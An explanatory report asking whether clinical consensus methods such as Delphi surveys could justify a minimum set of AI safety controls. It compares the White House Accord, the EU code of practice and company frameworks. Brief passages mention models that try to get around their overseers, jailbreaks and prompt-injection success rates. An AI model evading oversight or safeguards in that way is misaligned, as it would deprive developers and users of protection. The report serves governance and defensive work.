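# Justifying a minimum set of AI safety controls by expert consensus

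## What a minimum set of AI safety controls is

An AI safety control is a technical or organisational measure meant to reduce a risk from an AI system. A minimum set is the list of controls that every deployer in a stated class must have, though each may add others. The class can be as wide as every business that offers a chatbot to the public, or as narrow as the few companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Companies began to publish their own safety policies in 2023, the European Union followed with a code in 2025, and in December 2026 six American companies told the White House that they would have "minimum internal standards" in place by the end of January. Most of these lists came with no explanation of how the controls were chosen. Clinical researchers have a procedure for such choices, based on repeated rounds of expert rating, but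 it is an open question whether it could be used for AI safety controls.

This report uses "control" in a broad sense that includes measures such as a lock on a server room. Researchers also use the phrase "AI control" more narrowly, for methods of keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to get around its overseers.

### The families of controls

Testing before release comes first. In an uplift trial, for instance, a developer lets people without specialist training use a model on a dangerous task and measures how much it helps them. Anthropic ran such trials on biological threats with its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by the evaluation organisation METR. Filtering acts on a model's inputs or outputs. For example, a classifier, a second program that recognises dangerous text, reads each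 answer and blocks those that describe how to make a nerve agent. With monitoring, a company watches the system in use and steps in when something looks wrong. *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists four places to watch: the hardware, the users' prompts, the model's internal computations and its outputs.

Access limits determine who may use a model and how. For example, a company may give a new model to vetted customers some weeks before opening it to everyone. Weight security guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it generates output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can retrain it to drop its safeguards, so a careful developer encrypts the file and gives few employees access. Incident reporting means telling somebody outside the team when things go wrong. Stan (2026) reports in *Super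 Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the US government plans a channel for AI companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), to be built by Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary. In an outside audit, people whom the company pays but does not direct check whether the other controls work.

Filters, monitors and staged access are deployment safeguards because they apply when a model is released or in use. Unlike the other controls, reporting and audits don't stop harm by themselves. Their value depends on having other controls to check and on someone acting on the findings. A list made up mostly of audits and reports can look complete but contain very few controls that stop a user from getting a dangerous answer.

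### What "minimum" means, and why people want one

A company's full safety programme contains far more than any minimum set, including research on its own models, staff training, and measures that make sense only for its own products. The company may drop any of these extras, but it is in breach if it drops an item from the minimum set. A best-practice list, by contrast, describes what the most careful firms do so that others can imitate them, and no firm is obliged to follow all of it.

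A ceiling is the most that anyone may demand, and it is easy to confuse with a minimum. If Congress wrote four duties into law and barred the states from adding a fifth, those four would be a minimum for companies and a ceiling for state legislatures. This is plausible, since Congress has already tried to override state AI rules, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026).

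The most obvious reason to keep the list short is cost. The policies in METR's comparison come from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and others that can pay for specialist testers. A firm of twenty people that builds a product on somebody else's model cannot, and a long list will either drive it out of the market or lead it to claim it has done things it has not. Auditors also need a short list, with each item worded so that a company can fail it. A shared minimum would also make companies easier to compare. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks when they assess their models while most other companies do not, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whose models are under better control. Medicine had a similar problem with trials that measured different things, and researchers responded with core outcome sets, which are agreed minimum lists of the outcomes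 that every trial of a condition should report.

One worry about a minimum set is that firms will do only what is on the list, and another is that the list may become fixed too early. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that early rules risk entrenching measures that do not work, while delay leaves society exposed. The paper is about SB 53, a California law that mostly avoids choosing controls. Under the law, large developers design and publish their own practices, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. This gives evidence time to build up, but in the meantime there is no common minimum of safeguards, only a common list of topics on which each developer has to publish something.

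There is also a technical objection to a short list of controls. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers layer safeguards because every safeguard has weaknesses, and a later layer may stop what an earlier one missed. Even so, according to developers' own figures up to mid-2025, attackers who get ten attempts at a prompt injection (an input crafted to circumvent a model's safeguards) still succeed about half the time. Anyone who cuts thirty controls to eight is assuming that the other twenty-two were redundant. Bengio and colleagues also report important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use, so that assumption would be difficult to justify at present.

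### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. xAI appears as SpaceX in the December statement. The accord is two pages long, including a page for signatures, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

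The signatories committed to four "layers of controls and audits". In the first, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure the models do not hack into systems. In the second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same checks. In the fourth, an independent board committee receives everyone's reports.

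Only the first layer contains controls that act on a model; the other three check on the first. The first layer lists dangers to watch for but doesn't specify any test, filter or security measure. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the wording, under which the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", presumably by the company. An auditor could then pass a company with modest intentions and fail one with ambitious ones, and nobody could compare the two results.

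The Accord set no deadlines. These came on 3 December 2026, when the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the government's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", and it "will aim" to have held a meeting of the independent board committee. Both quotations are from a White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, and the pledges remain voluntary.

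The phrase "minimum internal standards" is the closest anyone in the US government has come to asking these companies for a minimum set, but it is ambiguous. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards, in which case there will be six minimums. But according to Mascellino, the signatories also agreed in September to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which points towards a shared text. The companies' standards are also due about two weeks before the task force's deadline for settling how the government should handle AI. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until around 12 February. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers.

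The reporting suggests that very few people negotiated the four layers. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, began thinking about the pact at a state dinner the week before the signing. According to reports gathered in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), he pitched it at the dinner and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Neither the White House nor the companies published a longer list of candidate controls, a criterion for choosing among them, or any evidence used to make the choice.

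The four layers may still be right. Internal checks, outside audit and board oversight are familiar from banking, and a short text that six rivals will sign has some value. But no document explains why the security of model weights is missing. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the companies are "going to be policing each other". *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, may let industry leaders formalise this arrangement by setting up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. That organisation would need a way to choose its standards.

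### The European code and the company frameworks

The European list is much longer. The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models, those that the Act classes as carrying systemic risk. Signatories make ten commitments: to adopt a safety framework, identify systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, put safety mitigations in place, secure the model, report on it to the EU's AI Office, assign responsibility within the company, report serious incidents and keep records.

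Much of the chapter concerns procedure. Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, requires a signatory to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company decides where the tiers lie. This goes further than the Accord, since an auditor can at least check that the tiers exist and are measurable, but two companies could comply fully while tolerating very different levels of danger.

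The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. They produced three public drafts and a final text in a little under ten months, with comments from more than a thousand participants in industry, research and civil society. Anyone can trace how a measure changed from draft to draft, which nobody can do for the Accord. The AI Office did not publish a rule for deciding which measures to include, and the chairs used their judgement after reading the comments. Participants did not rate the candidate measures, and a measure did not need the support of an agreed share of them to be included.

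Company frameworks developed in a third way, through practice. METR introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and by December 2025 twelve had done so. METR read all twelve and found nine recurring elements. Every framework has deployment mitigations, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven cover security of model weights. Capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add protections), conditions for halting deployment and evaluation schedules each appear in nine. Eight include conditions for halting development, and seven promise to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing, so that the results do not understate the danger.

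The table sets the three lists against the families of controls.

| Family | White House Accord | EU code, safety chapter | Company frameworks (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Capability monitoring during training; no test specified | Model evaluations as part of risk analysis | 9 schedule evaluations; 7 promise full elicitation |
| Filtering and access limits | No mention | Examples of possible mitigations | 12 have deployment mitigations of the company's choosing |
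| Monitoring | First layer | During use as well as before release | Not a separate element |
| Security of model weights | No mention | A commitment of its own | 11 |
| Incident reporting | Reports to the board only | Serious incidents, to authorities | Not a separate element |
| Outside audit | Third layer | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | 12 have accountability measures, which vary |

Treating the last column as a consensus and taking the minimum from it calls for caution, partly because the twelve companies did not reach their views separately. They worked from an idea METR had put forward, most of them after a joint pledge, and they could read one another's policies. The same heading can also cover quite different contents. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, while Google DeepMind's covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation,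 automated AI research and misaligned models. The elements that recur across company policies are also those that companies were willing to promise, which may or may not be the ones that prevent harm.

Even taken at face value, the counts give a minimum set only once someone chooses a cut-off. If an element must appear in all twelve frameworks, the set has three items, probably the three vaguest. A cut-off of 70%, which medical panels often use, gives seven. That excludes conditions for halting development, which eight of the twelve companies (67%) include, but one more company would bring them in. METR did not compile its counts for this purpose, and neither it nor the companies have published a cut-off.

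## How clinical researchers agree on a minimum

Clinical researchers who follow the standard method for core outcome sets choose their cut-off before anyone votes. These sets list outcomes, meaning what a trial measures to find out whether a treatment works, such as survival, pain or blindness.

### Why trials need a shared list

Suppose three teams test treatments for the same disease. One counts deaths, another surveys patients about tiredness, and the third measures a protein in the blood. Even if all three do careful work, nobody can statistically pool their results in a meta-analysis or tell a patient which treatment did best.

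*The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) cites a review of cancer trials that found more than 25,000 outcomes appearing only once or twice, and a survey of 10,000 schizophrenia trials that found 2,194 different measurement scales. Researchers who use the same name for an outcome may still mean different things by it. For example, those studying bowel cancer surgery had 17 definitions of a leak from the rejoined bowel. Much of the evidence then becomes unusable. In 102 of 143 systematic reviews from Cochrane, a medical research network, the reviewers could not obtain the findings on key outcomes from the trials they included.

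Selective reporting adds to the problem. A team that measures ten outcomes can publish only the three that came out well, and researchers are more likely to report an outcome fully when the result is statistically significant. Readers cannot tell whether a missing outcome came out badly or was never measured. If every trial of a condition has to report the same few outcomes, readers can see when one is missing. Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011), in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, add that researchers who choose outcomes on their own may favor those that suit their own needs over those that matter most to patients or clinicians.

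Rheumatologists were among the first to seek agreement on what clinical trials should measure. Two of them noticed that European and North American trials in rheumatoid arthritis used different endpoints, and in 1992 they and their colleagues held the first conference of a group called OMERACT to agree on common ones. Patients had no part in the early work. When OMERACT held a workshop on their perspective in 2002, fatigue emerged as a major outcome that the specialists had left out of the core set. The group added it in 2006.

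The COMET Initiative (Core Outcome Measures in Effectiveness Trials) has spread the idea to the rest of medicine since 2010. Its handbook describes how to make a core outcome set, and its database held 227 published sets by the end of 2014.

### The COMET procedure

A team first decides which condition, patients and treatments the set is for. A set for prostate cancer might cover all patients or only those whose disease has not spread, and all treatments or only surgery. The team then checks whether anyone else is doing the same work. Researchers in Watford and Toronto were each planning a set for delirium and didn't know about each other until COMET put them in touch. Williamson and colleagues also recommend publishing a protocol before the study starts, so that outsiders can later see whether the team changed its rules.

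The team next compiles a long list of candidate outcomes, usually from a systematic review of published trials. Such a review only finds outcomes that earlier researchers thought worth measuring, so the team also interviews patients, or reviews studies that did, to find what those researchers missed. Two people then independently group different wordings of the same outcome under one name. This takes judgement and can shorten the list drastically. In a review of weight-loss surgery, for example, 41 ways of assessing weight became a single item.

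Researchers disagree somewhat over who should write the list. Sinha and colleagues wanted participants to start from an open question, because a prepared list may impose the researchers' views on them. Williamson and colleagues accept a prepared list as long as participants can add to it, and most teams now work this way.

The candidates then go into a Delphi survey. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed this method in the late 1940s and early 1950s, according to its own manual. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024), in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, define it by three features: participants answer anonymously, they answer more than once, and between rounds they see a controlled summary of the others' answers. A survey that opens with a prepared list is strictly a "modified" Delphi.

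Each participant scores every outcome from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 means of limited importance, 4 to 6 means important but not critical, and 7 to 9 means critical. After the round, the organisers send each participant the group's scores alongside their own, and everyone scores again. A Delphi survey needs at least two rounds, and most teams run two or three. Scoring is anonymous so that people don't defer to a senior or talkative colleague, though they may still drift towards the majority after seeing the group's scores. Organisers can show the scores of the whole panel together or of each stakeholder group separately, and this choice affects which outcomes are kept.

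Some participants also drop out between rounds. If those who find themselves in the minority are the ones who leave, the final round will overstate agreement. Williamson and colleagues consider a response rate of around 80% in each group satisfactory in most situations, and they advise organisers to compare the earlier scores of participants who left with those of participants who stayed.

A consensus threshold determines which outcomes make the list. Under the best-known version, an outcome is included if at least 70% of participants score it 7 to 9 and no more than 15% score it 1 to 3. This rule is meant to ensure that a core outcome has majority support and very little outright opposition. If 72 people on a panel of 100 score an outcome 7 to 9, 8 score it 4 to 6 and 20 score it 1 to 3, the outcome does not meet the threshold because too many people scored it low, even though its median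 score might well be 8.

The 70% threshold has no deeper justification. Other teams have required 75%, or 60% in three groups out of four, and Williamson and colleagues note that developers rarely justify their choice. Williamson and colleagues insist on fixing the rule in the protocol, because anyone who has already seen the scores could pick the rule that produces the list they want. With several stakeholder groups, the team must also decide whether an outcome needs the support of every group or just one. Requiring every group's support lets one group exclude what another cares about most, while requiring only one group's support may make the list too long to be a minimum.

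After the survey, representatives of the groups meet to discuss the results and vote on the final set. This meeting is the least standardised part of the procedure. It typically lasts about half a day, and some teams hold a separate one for patients, who may find it hard to contradict a senior doctor in person.

The set now specifies what to measure but not how, and two trials that both report "quality of life" from different questionnaires are still hard to compare. *How to select outcome measurement instruments* (Prinsen, Vohra and colleagues, 2016) sets out four steps for choosing instruments. The team defines precisely what it wants to measure and in whom, finds the existing instruments, assesses their quality and practicality, and selects one per outcome through another round of consensus. For fatigue in rheumatoid arthritis, researchers found 23 scales, of which six had enough evidence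 of validity to pass most of OMERACT's criteria. Of the 227 sets in COMET's review, only 84 covered how to measure the outcomes as well as what to measure.

### A worked example: newborn babies in hospital

*Core outcomes in neonatology* (Webbe, Duffy and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for every stage of one such project. The researchers had set out their plan two years earlier in *Developing, implementing and disseminating a core outcome set for neonatal medicine* (Webbe, Brunton and colleagues, 2017). The project covered all research on babies in neonatal units in high-income countries, regardless of how early they were born or how ill they were. Parents and former patients pressed for this broad scope, arguing that "a sick baby is a sick baby".

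For the long list, the team found 362 outcomes: 216 in 76 large trials and 146 in 62 publications based on interviews and similar research. The steering group removed 19 duplicates and merged another 239 into closely related outcomes, which left 104. This shortened the list by about 70% before any participant scored it. Most of this was tidying up, but whoever merges the items also decides what the panel can vote on.

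Participants from four stakeholder groups scored the 104 outcomes in round one and suggested ten more, which brought the total to 114 for rounds two and three. Many participants dropped out before the end.

| Stakeholder group | Started round 1 | Completed round 1 | Completed round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents and former patients | 244 | 111 | 53 |
| Nurses and allied professionals | 53 | 44 | 33 |
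| Doctors | 83 | 74 | 59 |
| Researchers | 34 | 31 | 28 |
| Total | 414 | 260 | 173 |

Only 22% of the parents and former patients who started the survey finished it, compared with 71% of the doctors. Webbe and colleagues compared the round-one scores of people who stopped after that round with those of people who completed every round, and found significant differences on 19 outcomes. For 17 of these, the difference would not have changed whether the outcome met the threshold, and the team referred the other two to the consensus meeting. This is fairly reassuring about the views people held when they left, but it doesn't show how they would have scored the outcomes after seeing everyone else's answers.

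The threshold was strict: over 70% of each group had to score an outcome 7 to 9, and under 15% of each group could score it 1 to 3. Fifteen outcomes passed. (Nine published threshold rules, applied to the same scores, give anything from 5 to 44, as Webbe, Allin and colleagues (2023) found in *How to reach agreement*.)

The groups had different priorities. In round one, doctors' average scores correlated at 0.96 with researchers' but only 0.51 with parents'. By round three, all four groups put survival first and necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, second. But parents and former patients also had pain, suffering, bonding with the baby and parental involvement among their ten highest-scoring outcomes. Nurses and therapists had three of those four in their top ten, and doctors and researchers had none. The final set includes none of the four. It does include chronic lung disease,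 which was in no group's top ten. A rule that needs every group's support tends to favour outcomes that everyone rates fairly highly over outcomes that one or two groups care about a great deal.

Sixteen people came to the consensus meeting: five parents or former patients, three nurses or therapists, five doctors and three researchers. They considered 38 outcomes, made up of the 15 that had passed, 21 that at least 70% of some group had called critical, and the two from the check on dropouts. They discussed each outcome and then voted anonymously. An outcome needed 70% of the votes to pass, which meant at least 12 of the 16.

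The final set has twelve outcomes. Five are illnesses or injuries: sepsis, necrotising enterocolitis, brain damage visible on a scan, chronic lung disease and retinopathy of prematurity (an eye disease). Trials need to report the last two only for babies born early. Four more are the child's ability to see, hear, move and think, and the other three are survival, quality of life and adverse events, which here means harm from treatment. The accuracy scores in the 2023 analysis by Webbe and colleagues imply that eleven of the twelve came from the fifteen that had passed the survey. The sixteen people at the meeting therefore left out four outcomes that had passed the survey of 173 people and added one that had not.

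### Standards for the procedure itself

*Core Outcome Set-STAndards for Development* (Kirkham, Davis and colleagues, 2017) sets out eleven minimum standards, known as COS-STAD, that a doctor can use to judge whether a core outcome set was developed properly.

| Area | No. | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1 | State the setting, such as research or routine care |
| | 2 | State the health condition |
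| | 3 | State the patient population |
| | 4 | State the treatments or other interventions |
| Stakeholders | 5 | Involve people who will use the set in research |
| | 6 | Involve health professionals who know the patients |
| | 7 | Involve patients or their representatives |
| Consensus process | 8 | Take account of professionals' and patients' views in the initial list |
| | 9 | Fix the scoring method and the definition of consensus in advance |
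| | 10 | Fix in advance the rules for including, dropping and adding outcomes |
| | 11 | Word the outcomes so that they are not ambiguous |

These standards are themselves a minimum set, and Kirkham and colleagues used a Delphi survey to choose them. An open survey of experts produced 16 candidates. Four groups then rated them: developers of core outcome sets, journal editors, users such as trialists and guideline writers, and patient representatives. They added four more candidates after the first round. In the second round, 233 people took part, and eight of the 20 candidates reached the threshold, a score of 7 to 9 from at least 70% of every group.

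The project's management group decided the other twelve. Its members unanimously accepted two and excluded six, then discussed the remaining four and accepted one. Three of the eleven standards were therefore included despite failing the project's own test. The group had reasons, such as including standard 10 for consistency with standard 9. But it had no patient representative among its members, and only eleven patient representatives had completed the survey.

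One rejected candidate would have required the long list to be based on a systematic review. The management group thought such a review desirable but would not call it essential without evidence that other ways of gathering outcomes were inadequate. That is a demanding test for a minimum, and it is doubtful that all eleven accepted standards would pass it.

Asking people who run consensus projects to agree on what makes a good one is circular, but that does not make the standards wrong, and most of them are hard to object to. They are also demanding. Kirkham and colleagues thought that few existing sets would meet all eleven. Patients had taken part in developing only 44 of the 227 sets published by the end of 2014, although they were participants in 88% of the projects under way in April 2016, according to Williamson and colleagues. All the standards concern how developers work, so a team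 could follow every one of them and still choose outcomes that turn out to be of little use.

COS-STAR, a companion checklist published in *Core Outcome Set–STAndards for Reporting* (Kirkham, Gorst and colleagues, 2016), lists 18 items that developers should disclose, including every outcome considered at the start, the number of people at each stage, the definition of consensus, any departures from the protocol and any conflicts of interest. With this information, a critic can at least find where an outcome dropped out. Kirkham, Gorst and colleagues chose the items through a two-round Delphi survey and a one-day meeting, and they warn against using the checklist to grade the quality of a set. Researchers are still studying the method, and one review of their work, the COMET Initiative's *Methods research in core outcome set development and implementation for health research*, is due to run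 until July 2027.

### Other formal ways of reaching agreement

The Delphi survey is one of several structured methods that people often confuse. In another, the nominal group technique, a small group meets in person. McMillan, King and Tully (2016), in *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques*, describe four stages. First, participants spend up to twenty minutes silently writing down ideas. Second, they take turns reading out one idea at a time, without discussion, until nobody has a new one. Third, the group clarifies the ideas and merges similar ones. Fourth, everyone privately ranks a few favourites, often five, and the facilitator adds up the points. Everyone knows who proposed each idea, but the rankings are confidential.

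The nominal group technique takes hours, while a Delphi survey takes weeks or months, and it is better at producing ideas. McMillan and colleagues cite a recommended maximum of seven people per group, which makes it hard to present the result as the view of a whole profession. They suggest a Delphi survey for guidelines, where support from more experts can give the result authority.

Panels using the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method instead judge which patients a procedure is appropriate for. RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the method in the 1980s to find out whether doctors were performing operations on the wrong patients. According to *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001), researchers first review the evidence and write a long list of very specific cases, such as a patient with severe angina despite the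 best drugs, two diseased arteries and a moderately weakened heart. Panellists rate the balance of benefit and harm in each case from 1 to 9, ignoring cost. They rate the cases alone at home, then individually again at a one- or two-day meeting where they discuss their differences.

The operation counts as "appropriate" for that case if the median rating is 7 to 9 and the panel is not too divided. Nobody pushes panellists to agree, and a split panel is a legitimate result. The discussion is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from disagreement caused by tiredness or misreading. In a further round, panellists can rate whether a procedure is "necessary", meaning that doctors must offer it to such patients. This comes closer to a minimum standard of care than a core outcome set does, because panellists judge what the treatment will do to the patient, while members of a core outcome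 panel only rate how much an outcome matters.

In a consensus conference, specialists present the evidence, and a separate, neutral panel of professionals and community members writes the recommendations. The US National Institutes of Health held the first in 1977 to help bring research findings into clinical practice. Logullo and colleagues describe the method as relatively quick and cheap, but it has no standard decision rule, so two panels could hear the same evidence and reach their decisions in different ways.

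### What a core outcome set claims

A core outcome set lists the minimum outcomes that every trial of a given condition should measure and report. The COMET Initiative's *About COMET* makes clear that researchers may measure others too, and most will need to, because a trial usually has a question of its own. An outcome left out of the set can still be important. Pain in newborn babies, for example, matters even if a core set omits it, and a trial of a painkiller for them should measure it.

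The developers do not claim to have shown that measuring these outcomes improves health. Kirkham and colleagues, writing about COS-STAD, say that in principle a good set is one that people use and that leads to better results for patients, but that this effect is "far downstream" of the development project and nobody can assess it from the project's data. For a set to help a patient, trialists must adopt it, reviewers must pool the results, the pooled results must settle an open question, and doctors must change their practice.

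There is good evidence for the first of these steps in at least one field. Webbe and colleagues' neonatal paper cites a finding that 80% of relevant trials in rheumatoid arthritis reported the full core set. That is a considerable success for a voluntary standard, and it should make those trials easier to combine. The finding covers what researchers report, not whether people with arthritis are any better off.

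## What panels of AI experts have agreed on so far

Nobody appears to have used the clinical procedure to choose a minimum set of AI safety controls. But since 2023, several teams have asked groups of AI experts to rate safety practices, risks or policies, and some teams used repeated rounds. The experts readily agreed on many things that companies should do, but said much less about which of those a company could leave out.

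### Safety practices

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports a survey that asked 92 experts about 50 statements on what "AGI labs" should do. The term covers companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) and similar companies such as Microsoft and Meta. The statements came from existing and planned company practices, published proposals and conversations with experts. Fifty-one of the 92 experts replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023, and about half of those who replied worked at AGI labs.

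Respondents rated each statement from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or chose "I don't know". The survey had only one round, so it was not a Delphi survey. Most respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. On average, 85.2% agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices had the support of 98%, including risk assessment before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, and red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The least popular idea, that labs should notify other labs before they deploy a powerful model, still had an average score of 0.4.

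Agreement this broad is little help to anyone who needs a short list. Applying the usual clinical threshold to these answers would require at least 70% of respondents to agree with a practice and no more than 15% to disagree, with "don't knows" counted in the total. The published figures show that five practices would fail: notifying other labs, notifying people whom a model will harm, letting rival labs inspect a model, avoiding sudden jumps in capability, and adopting a general risk management framework. A few others may fail too, but the "minimum" could still have as many as 45 items. Respondents also suggested 50 more practices that they thought were missing.

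The statements were easy to agree with because they were so general. One reads, "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." It doesn't specify who the auditors are, what they may see, or what happens if the model fails. Schuett and colleagues suspect that this abstract wording raised agreement, but they call the result "a feature, not a bug", since others can work out the details of practices that already have support. Respondents also didn't have to choose between practices. Half finished the survey in 11 minutes or less, which allows an average of at most 22 seconds for each of the 30 compulsory statements.

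How the practices ranked is more informative than the level of agreement. Of the measures in the White House Accord, outside audits ranked third out of 50, a board risk committee 26th and an internal audit team 36th. Restrictions on who may use a model and how, which the Accord leaves out, ranked fourth. With only 51 respondents, the order of neighbouring items may be due to chance. Still, the Accord's negotiators devoted two of its four layers to measures in the lower half of the list.

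In another survey, in 2024, 76 experts rated 27 measures against the systemic risks of general-purpose AI, such as risks to critical infrastructure and democratic processes. They then picked the combinations of measures they preferred, which is closer to making a choice. The researchers drew eight priorities from the answers, and outside audits ranked near the top. Asking about combinations is an improvement because two effective measures can largely duplicate each other. An expert might rate both outside audits and red teaming highly but want only one of them in a set of eight. The answers were still judgements about how well the measures would work rather than measured effects.

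### Three Delphi surveys on risks and policies

Later teams used Delphi surveys. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined which AI risks are most severe and who should deal with them. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a RAND report, assessed which approaches are most promising for making an AI catastrophe less likely. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) examined where European experts disagree about regulating AI.

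| | Saeri and colleagues | Romanosky and colleagues | Ojanen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 272 experts in 37 countries | 24 US experts | 29 European experts |
| Dates | September to November 2025 | January to February 2025 | Mid-2024 |
| Rounds | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Took part in every round | 214 | Unclear, perhaps 16 | 12 |
| What they judged | 24 risks | 11 categories of law and policy | Forecasts, priorities and policy options |

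The size of the RAND panel is uncertain because two sources give different counts. RAND's summary gives the number of participants as 24, but not how many finished. ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a short digest of the report, gives 16, which may be the number who completed all three rounds or may be a mistake.

The MIT-led survey is by far the largest. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, under two scenarios. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic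 and cost-effective efforts". Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw the spread of everyone's answers and the reasons given for them.

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With pragmatic mitigations, their average estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% for AI with dangerous capabilities, from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17% to 7% for competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states. The estimate remained at least 5% for every risk.

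Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second scenario vague, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. One may have thought of encrypted model weights and outside testing, and another of an international treaty. Risks that started high also had more room to fall. The drop from 21.5% to 12% is therefore a poor estimate of how much a good set of controls would reduce risk. The team did not ask which mitigations work or which ones anyone should adopt, and it suggested a separate Delphi survey to find out.

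The panel's answers on responsibility are more useful for a minimum set, which has to state which companies it binds. For nearly all the risks, experts rated the responsibility of general-purpose model developers, and of governments, regulators and standards bodies, at 4 or 5 out of 5. They rated companies that deploy other people's models as moderately to highly responsible for many risks. The team set a demanding threshold for consensus on these ratings, requiring at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. Most of the ratings for general-purpose developers met this threshold.

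The experts did not agree on priorities, however. When the team asked them to name the three risks that concerned them most, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. People who want a minimum set to cover "the main risks" would first need to agree on what those are.

Summaries can also present findings about risks as findings about remedies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the survey, says the experts point to the need for "rules and enforcement". Some of them did call for regulation in their comments. But the panel never rated any rule or means of enforcement, so this conclusion is mainly the research team's own, though it may well be sensible.

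The RAND panel judged 11 broad types of law and policy rather than particular safeguards. The two it considered most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. Participants were not very optimistic about any of the 11, and by the end they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them. According to ThinkTankWeekly, the experts thought the measures would work best on AI developers and worst on malicious users. This is plausible, since laws and standards mostly affect people who intend to comply with them.

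Ojanen and colleagues ran a "Policy Delphi", a variant of the Delphi method meant to bring out disagreement. They invited 203 experts. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, including seven newcomers. Only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second. The team didn't show the panel the full first-round results or ask anyone to reconsider an answer. That makes sense if the aim is to collect opinions, but it leaves out the feedback that normally helps a Delphi panel reach agreement.

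The team measured consensus by adding up the two neighbouring answers with the most support. It counted a total of at least 80% as high consensus, 70% as medium and 60% as low. This can give odd results. When asked whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models, 41% of the panel answered "unlikely" and 41% chose the neutral option, which the team's rule counted as high consensus.

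Some of the other results are clearer. Eighty per cent of the experts disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. Resources for the enforcing authorities ranked first among ways to keep European regulation up to date, with 84% rating them as important. Strong global governance of AI by 2030 was a more distant prospect: 86% considered it desirable, but only 28% considered it likely.

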